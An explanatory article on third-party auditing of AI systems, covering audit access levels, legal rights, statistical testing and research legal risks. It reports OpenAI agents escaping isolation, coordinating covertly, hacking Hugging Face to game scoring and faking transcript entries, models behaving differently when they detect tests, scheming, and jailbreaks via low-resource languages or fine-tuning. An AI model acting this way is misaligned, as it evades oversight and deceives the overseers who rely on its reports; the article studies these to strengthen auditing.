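# Third-party auditors' access to the data and processes of AI systems, and its limits

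## Auditors, what they examine, and the three kinds of access

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of how the system behaves, or of how an organisation builds and runs it, against a stated expectation. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, welfare agencies to flag suspected fraud, courts and parole boards to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, and online platforms to choose what people see. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a wider range of uses. A third-party auditor is a person or body that examines a system to hold someone to account, and that is neither part of the audited organisation nor acting on its behalf. The auditee is the organisation being audited, whether it built the system or only uses it.

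Outside auditors can judge only what they can observe. Financial auditors routinely visit a company's premises and read its books. AI auditing has no such routine yet, and auditors' access ranges from using a public chat interface to working inside the developer's offices.

### Who does the work and who pays

Auditors in many industries classify audits as first-, second- or third-party, depending on who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines a supplier, usually to check that it has kept to its contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this scheme to compare audit systems in finance, food, medicine and other fields.

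Other authors draw the lines differently, and they disagree mostly over who pays the auditor. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) counts any contractor of the developer as a second party and reserves "third party" for those with no contract at all: researchers, journalists, regulators, civil society groups and affected communities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses a separate term, "external", for an independent auditor that the organisation hires. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), even another team at the same company can be a second party.

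HireVue, which sells software that scores job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the audit's scope and released the results through its own press channels. Hartmann and colleagues would call this a second-party audit rather than a third-party one, even though ORCAA is a separate firm.

However, whether an auditor counts as a third party should depend on whose behalf it acts, not on who pays it. Raji and colleagues tabulated ten third-party schemes outside AI, and in six of them, including financial statement audits and organic food certification, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. Who pays is still a reason to trust or doubt an auditor, because it affects the quality of the audit. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were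 paid from a common pool of money rather than by the inspected firm.

### What an auditor can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, lists nearly forty sources of information that an auditor might use, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. Most fall under seven headings, which apply just as well to a simpler system, such as a tool that one company sells and another uses to score recorded job interviews.

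| Object | What it is | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The software that turns inputs into outputs | The program that scores an interview |
| Training data | The examples from which the developer built the model | Past interviews and the ratings recruiters gave them |
| Records of decisions | Inputs and outcomes of real cases | Each applicant's score, and whether the employer invited them back |
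| Logs | Automatic records of events and changes | The date of each software update; every time a recruiter overrode a score |
| Documentation | Descriptions of design, training and intended use | The vendor's technical manual |
| Internal tests | The developer's own results and methods | A bias test that the vendor ran before release |
| Staff and decision procedures | Interviews, minutes, emails, meetings | Recruiters' accounts of how they set the pass mark |

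The first three rows are mostly data, the last is process, and the rows between are a mix. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the tool passes 200 of the women and 300 of the men. An auditor with the records can calculate the pass rates, 0.20 and 0.30, and the difference between them, 0.10, which statisticians call the demographic parity gap. In symbols it is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's prediction for applicant x and A marks the applicant's group. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses this gap as its test of fairness. An auditor could also divide the rates. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below the four-fifths rule, a rough threshold for discrimination in US employment regulation.

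These figures show that the tool passes fewer women. But an auditor has to question staff and read minutes and emails to find out why the employer chose that pass mark, whether recruiters ever overrule the score, and whether the vendor saw the gap before release and sold the product anyway.

An audit of process alone has the opposite weakness. Raji and colleagues report that ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation for a single candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Such a review can establish that a vendor has described a sensible bias check, but not that men and women get similar results. Hartmann and colleagues use "process access" for this arrangement, in which outsiders get only documents. In the full sense, process also includes what people do, which may differ from what the documents prescribe.

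Even when the data are good, people can also disagree about which measure to use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

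For general-purpose models, the case for examining process is at least as strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it is working to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider stationed inside a developer. Even so, querying a model cannot show an auditor who reads the monitoring alerts.

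### Depth: what the auditor may see

Every arrangement for access has to settle how much the auditor may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted the usual vocabulary from software testing and security:

- Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a system and observe its outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word.
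- White-box access opens up a model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the values it computes along the way for a given input) and its gradients (how far its output would shift if those numbers changed slightly), along with the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, logs, internal test results and staff.

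Black-, grey- and white-box access are increasing degrees of access to the system itself. Outside-the-box access, such as access to internal documentation, is separate, and an auditor can have much of one and none of the other. ORCAA read about HireVue's assessment without testing it, whereas an ordinary user can test a chatbot extensively without seeing its internal documentation. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

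*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses almost the same definitions of black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. But usage varies on training data. The glossary in Brundage and colleagues includes it in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. A developer's promise to give an auditor "white-box access" may therefore not cover training data, so the contract needs to specify whether it does.

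In practice, the depth of access tends to depend on who the auditor is. Vadlamani and colleagues match a company's own teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box, regulators with grey- or white-box, and independent researchers and civil society with black-box. Auditors need more than depth, and Goyal and colleagues add the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available to analyse the answers. An auditor limited to ten test interviews would learn little about a hiring tool, even with full access to its internals.

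### The gate: who may enter

The other thing to settle is who gets in, and here there are three possibilities.

Public access is open to anyone. For instance, the developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and evaluate. Public access can still be deep, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can inspect its internals.

A trusted intermediary is a body between auditor and auditee that vets requests, holds the data or runs the analysis. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, gives this job to a national authority in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator. A researcher who wants a very large platform's non-public data applies to the coordinator, which, as *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains, scrutinises the request before passing it to the platform. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026)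 describes the experience of one team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the coordinator in Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base, told the team it had failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence from commercial interests.

With restricted access, the auditee admits selected auditors on stated terms. For example, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models.

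### Rights, permissions and toleration

Two auditors may see the same things but differ in whether they can keep their access if the auditee changes its mind. An access right is a claim that the auditor can enforce by law. A permission lasts as long as the auditee wants it to, subject to any contract the two have signed. Toleration is weaker than either, because the auditee hasn't agreed to the access and simply hasn't stopped it.

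Much independent research on platforms has depended on the platforms tolerating it. Raji and colleagues mention that researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist demand over their study of Facebook's advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Working with permission is safer for auditors, but the company being audited sets the terms. Hartmann and colleagues note that Twitter became the most heavily researched social network because of an open data interface, which it has since closed.

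Agreements between AI developers and evaluators are also permissions. The nonprofit METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September 2026, but outside evaluators cannot enforce such a pledge. Four outside assessors signed agreements with the company on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these voluntary agreements but points out that they provide less access than Altman had pledged.

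A legal right to access is newer. Before the DSA, researchers who wanted this type of platform data depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. Even with a right, getting data can still be slow. The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official said at about the same time that no researcher had yet obtained data.

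The law can compel any of the three kinds of access. The coordinators' vetting procedure does this through an official intermediary, but legal compulsion doesn't always require one. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act makes the city's police publish which surveillance technologies they use, and anyone may read the result. The DSA has a related rule for data already visible on a platform, but it limits access to researchers who meet conditions including independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding and data security (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has already fined X in enforcing that rule.

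The law can also require companies to give auditors restricted access. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. In the proposal that Raji and colleagues examined, the platform chose and paid the auditor. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for certain high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, checks the technical documentation and the procedures behind it. The Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data, which is the regulatory gap that Hartmann and colleagues' title refers to.

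### How access became the central dispute

The argument took its present shape around 2021. That October, Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* presented a plan by Deborah Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a Mozilla Foundation fellow. Raji argued that outsiders had uncovered many of the known algorithmic harms but had no legal protection, and that some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits against them. The plan called for a national incident-reporting system to show where audits were most needed, and an oversight board to certify auditors and set standards. Certified auditors would then get mandated access to data through a regulator. Raji thought the US Federal Trade Commission was well placed to run this because it already had wide access that it could share. Raji also conceded that the field had no professional code and no agreed standard for a thorough audit.

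In a comparison published the following year, Raji and colleagues argued from precedent. All thirteen audit schemes they tabulated had some way of getting confidential information. AI auditors had nothing comparable, which Raji and colleagues judged the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They rejected trade secrecy as an excuse, since other industries also have secrets and disclosure need not be direct. The US standards institute NIST, for instance, tests face-recognition products through an interface that protects the vendors' models. They acknowledged that their comparison was selective and that access may only matter when the auditor is also independent. Developers disputed that outsiders needed to see inside their systems. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to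 source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI accountability. One part of it, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), states that researchers, auditors and affected parties such as unions all need appropriate access. How much they need depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination, but commenters told the agency that judging how far someone could misuse an advanced model may take much more. One commenter pointed to the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city. NTIA also identified risks: researchers might face lawsuits, developers might lose trade secrets or have their safeguards undermined, and the people in the data might lose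 their privacy. Because of the risks to safeguards and privacy, it concluded that researchers have to be vetted before they see certain components.

Neither document created a right of access, and in November 2026 Goyal and colleagues still described the dispute over access as unresolved. Their example is the aftermath of a breach in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

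## What an auditor can learn at each depth of access

The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI could read what the agents had written but could not query the main model, while a member of the public can ask a chatbot anything but cannot see the records. Which of them learns more depends on the claim they want to check.

### An audit as a test of a claim

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function g of the system f, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the hiring tool that passed 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, a rule might allow the two pass rates to differ by at most 0.05. Then g(f) is the demographic parity gap minus 0.05. The measured gap is 0.10, so the tool appears to break the rule. But the auditor has only a sample, and so must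 start from a presumption (the "null hypothesis") and keep it unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Here the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.14, entirely above 0.05, so an auditor who presumed compliance can reject that presumption.

Now suppose the employer hands over records for only 20 women and 20 men, and 4 of the women and 6 of the men passed. The gap is still 0.10, but the interval runs from 0.17 in the women's favour to 0.37 against them. With so few records, the auditor can no longer reject compliance, and the employer passes the audit. If the auditor presumes a violation instead, the same employer fails until it provides better evidence. Cen and Alur point out that the presumption decides who carries the burden of proof, and therefore who has a reason to open the records.

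New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify whether auditors should presume compliance or what period the data must cover. Because a significance test can reject a presumption but not confirm it, auditors who presume that a fair tool complies could collect data indefinitely without getting the result the rules require.

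Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes the same approach for the most capable models, with outside evaluators verifying or falsifying developers' specific safety claims.

### Black-box access: asking questions

With black-box access, an auditor can run a set of test cases, write trick prompts by hand, search automatically for inputs that cause failures, or try attacks developed on another model. Cen and Alur consider this access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it produces evidence about the system people will use. Training data or a description of the training procedure can't replace it, because two models built from the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on choices such as the learning algorithm and its settings.

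Queries work best for testing claims about averages over ordinary cases, such as pass rates, and much less well for claims about rare failures. If an auditor draws 3,000 requests at random from normal use and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service handling a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times. That bound also doesn't apply to people trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards, because they don't pick requests at random. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

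The paper lists other weaknesses. The auditor can't separate the model from the filters around it, so it may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer.

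### Two systems with identical answers

Suppose two vendors, Alder and Birch, sell programs, and any applicant would get the same score from both. Alder's engineers tried several versions, found a gap of 0.10 between men and women in all of them, and kept the most accurate. Birch's engineers found an equally accurate version with a gap of 0.03, but dropped it to avoid delaying the launch. Birch's program also contains a leftover component that guesses the applicant's sex from their voice, but the guess has no weight in the score.

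Alder's program gives applicant x the score h(x). Birch's gives h(x) + 0 · v(x), where v(x) is the guess about the applicant's sex. The two scores are equal for every x, so any set of answers is equally likely under either program. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of queries would give the auditor evidence about which program it was testing.

With white-box access, the auditor could find v(x) and see that changing a single number would make the score depend on sex. But it could not learn from the weights that Birch had rejected a fairer version. It would need test records, emails or an engineer willing to talk.

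Whether this matters depends on the claim. A bias audit under Local Law 144 concerns outcomes, so the two tools would get the same result. Querying the tools doesn't help an auditor establish what the vendor knew or intended, which Cen and Alur note is relevant to culpability in much of US law.

### Grey-box and white-box access: looking inside

Even partial access to a model's internals can reveal near misses. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request all twenty times it is tested, while the probabilities it assigns to possible next words show a 2% chance each time that it would have begun to comply. These probabilities also help an auditor look for weaknesses, because the auditor can reword the request and see whether that chance rises or falls, instead of waiting for an outright failure.

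As far as the public knew in 2024, outside audits of the leading models had used black-box access with at most a few supporting documents. Casper and colleagues argued that year for deeper access, saying that full access would let auditors use three main additional techniques.

The first is a stronger kind of attack. For a small change δ to an input x, the model's error L changes by roughly ∇L(x) · δ, where ∇L(x) is the gradient. A standard attack on an image classifier therefore nudges every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

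x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. An auditor limited to queries could estimate the gradient by changing the values one at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries for each step of an attack. With white-box access, one backward pass through the model gives the whole gradient. Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by small amounts, but an auditor can still use gradients to choose which substitutions to try. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester wouldn't think of.

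Auditors without access to a model's internals can still get some of the benefit of gradient-based attacks. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient method on an openly available model and reusing the result. But an auditor who does this can't tell how many more weaknesses they would have found by running the method on the target model itself.

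Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal values (activations) represent, can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If an auditor can only query the chatbot, the only evidence it can gather against this is a set of answers in which it doesn't happen. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model may not represent the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than the set of answers, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

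An auditor who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of examples, can test for abilities the developer has suppressed rather than removed. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor needs to know this if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or someone might steal it.

Later work mostly extends the argument to newer models. For instance, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) apply it to outside evaluations of general-purpose models and combine it with methods for secure remote access.

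### Outside-the-box access: tracing a fault to its source

Auditors use training data, code and internal records mainly to find the causes of a model's faults. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier users had overlooked. Casper and colleagues cite these cases to show how an auditor can trace faults to the data. Outside auditors can also use a developer's internal test results to see which tests they don't need to repeat.

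Facebook's news feed shows what an auditor might learn from the training procedure. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, one of the formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about the weighting much earlier, but would still have needed data on real posts to measure its effect.

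### When the model recognises the test

When an auditor queries a program that scores interviews, the answers are bound to reflect how the program behaves in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences. Cen and Alur list this as an advantage of AI systems, but it no longer holds for the most capable general-purpose models, which sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

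Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, gives figures from an experiment that edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. When the experimenters deleted passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who could only query o3 would have recorded something like 13.2%, and could not have run the experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

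An auditor who reads a model's chain of thought can still miss its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being evaluated in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the related internal representations in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

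Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. The figures don't fully support this, since they come from a few models, and editing a model's reasoning may change its behaviour in other ways. But they do cast particular doubt on black-box tests that find no deception, because a deceptive model would have the most reason to behave well under test.

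### What each level of access can support

Brundage and colleagues combine these points in their January 2026 proposal. Their table of access types includes several that the 2024 categories did not list separately. An auditor might get a version of the model with few safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and the production version, to see what users will get. The others include the rules for routing requests between models, computing records that could reveal an undisclosed training run, and the chance to observe meetings.

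They then define four levels of assurance, each of which adds to the access below it:

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions, with word probabilities and chain of thought; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
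| 2. Moderate | Partial view of internals; all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Full internals and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
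| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They judged the first level achievable at the time and expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026, while the top two still needed technical work. They call the model access at the first level "black-box", but Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box because it includes probabilities.

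### Timing is part of depth

An auditor with full access to a model's weights can still examine the model too late. Apollo Research writes that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model or earlier versions of it for months.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during this earlier period. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered they could leave messages for one another in the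 store they installed software from, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed that the scoring program would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI had never implemented a transcript check. Some agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. So even an auditor with complete logs may have to check that they are genuine.

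The main model involved was internal, and OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but an outsider with earlier access would also have had to be watching the right records. OpenAI had full access and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), was unaware of the attack while it was going on.

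Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes a related argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It lists four claims a developer should be able to make: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Testing the final model mainly provides evidence about the second claim.

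Scheming may also be easier to detect in earlier checkpoints. A scheming model can avoid detection only if it is good at acting covertly and its reasoning is hard to read, and an earlier version may not meet both conditions. Apollo Research accepts that scheming might be undetectable at every stage, in which case testing during training would not help. The case for such testing depends on how much easier detection is during training, which is still uncertain.

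Findings also go out of date after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that certificates lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

### Access after an incident

METR's findings changed as OpenAI gave it more data. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, METR took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of some project. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then learned that PHASEONE was part of an agent's name, usually the name of one agent that had assigned work to many others. With the larger set, METR could also check for missing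 transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written.

METR could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts, so it can check whether someone planted instructions in a document that the assistant read. The company that built the model can check for tampered training data. A regulator that sees only the outputs has to experiment on a substitute model, and its conclusions about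 the cause are much less certain. All three have to work quickly, because systems rarely save activations or the exact text the model was given, and if the provider updates the model without notice, an outsider may be unable to reproduce the failure.

For this reason, some evaluators want arrangements in place before the next incident. METR has proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter calling for outside evaluators to examine significant incidents and training practices as well as the systems themselves.

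### The case for staying outside

Outsiders have uncovered some of the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination without seeing inside the system. For the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of faces through commercial products and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores with their later records without needing the code. In both cases, the auditors were trying to show that a disparity existed, and a sound sample of results is enough for that. Deeper access matters more when auditors need to test a claim that a failure will never happen or explain why one occurred.

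Working from outside also has practical advantages. Cen and Alur note that the same black-box test can be used on many products, still works after a vendor redesigns its model, and requires less technical skill. Deeper audits are expensive and produce a lot of material. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days, and many of the transcripts were so long that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* also notes that the computing required for thorough tests can limit how much testing an auditor does and so weaken its evidence.

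Deeper access can also make auditors less independent, because they usually need the company's cooperation to get it. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with developers and that it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

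## Public access and the legal risks of using it

An auditor who uses only what any customer or citizen can get does not need the company's cooperation, and so has no relationship with it to protect. But the company can close the auditor's account, charge for the data or go to court. In 2022 Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, warned that fear of lawsuits was significantly hindering good-faith research into algorithmic harm.

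### Methods open to anyone

The simplest method is to send test questions to a product through its website or its API (an interface that lets programs send requests) and score the answers. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into four languages with little training text, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% of them in at least one of the four languages.

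When a system displays its results on web pages, an auditor can scrape them, using a program that loads each page and saves the relevant details. Le Chen and colleagues used scraping in 2018 to study the search engines that recruiters use to find candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. They collected results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, covering about 855,000 candidates, and inferred each candidate's gender from their first name. For roughly a third of the job titles, women tended to rank lower than men. Controlled experiments suggested that the sites did not use gender directly, so the gap probably came from other features of the résumés.

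To test whether a site treats people differently, auditors can create accounts or browsers that pose as users, known as sock puppets. They make the profiles identical except for one trait, have them behave the same way, and compare what each one sees. In a 2015 study, Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta ran 1,000 simulated browsers, set half to "male" and half to "female" in Google's ad settings, and sent them all to job websites. Google then showed adverts for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. Since the browsers were otherwise alike, the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference, but the researchers could not tell whether Google's system or the advertiser's choices had led to it.

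Sock puppets imitate real users only crudely, so some auditors ask real users to donate their data. Volunteers install a browser extension or download their records and send them to the auditor. The auditor removes personal details before comparing what different people saw. The Markup, a news organisation, paid a panel of more than 1,000 Facebook users to share what the site showed them. In January 2021 it reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panel members, although chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told the US Senate the previous October that the company had stopped. People who agree to take part may differ from other users, but this matters little when auditors are checking a claim that something never happens.

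When a public body uses the system, anyone can file a public-records request for its data or documents. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores from a Florida sheriff's office this way. Occasionally a request yields far more, as when the city of Rotterdam gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the model it had used to flag welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with the model's training data. The journalists ran invented profiles through the model, changing one detail at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published the results in 2023. However, these requests don't cover a private employer's hiring tool, and agencies can refuse them on grounds such as trade secrecy.

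A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see or stop the tests that auditors run on their own computers. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples. For less than $200, they cut the rate at which it refused harmful requests to about 1%.

### Terms, bans and prices

Most of these methods depend on a service that the company controls, and the company's terms of service often forbid them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited common safety tests, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms also allow them to close a researcher's account or sue the researcher. The paper reports that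 OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though it describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, and the researcher Gary Marcus found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce scenes and characters from copyrighted films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and new accounts are hard to open because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney threatens to pursue users who knowingly infringe copyright, and Longpre and colleagues think this deters research into whether the model itself infringes. Openly available weights can also have conditions. For example, the Llama 2 licence ends if the user brings the model's outputs into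 intellectual property litigation.

Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they responded to the terms of service by choosing safer topics, such as text instead of images, or by sharing their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had decided to do the research anyway. It leaves out anyone who gave up the idea, so it can't show how much research the terms prevented.

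AI companies also have more control over outside research than social networks do. Social network posts are often public, but a chatbot's answers are visible only to the user who asked, and the leading models require an account. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers and found that few had an adequate appeals process for suspended accounts. It also found that thorough testing could be expensive and that most developers did not say clearly enough which version of a model was running.

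Social networks have closed their data interfaces or started charging for them. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers the replacement only to approved researchers.

### What anti-hacking law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding one's authorized access. Violating it can be a crime, and a company that suffers a large enough loss can sue. For decades it was unclear whether violating a website's terms of service also violated this law.

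In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2018 résumé study, and his colleague Alan Mislove asked a court to rule that the government could not prosecute them for a planned audit. They wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring sites to test the sites' algorithms for discrimination, but the sites' terms banned false accounts. In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaching a public website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, because otherwise private companies could in effect write the criminal law. He dismissed the case because the planned research was not criminal, but other courts did not have to follow his ruling.

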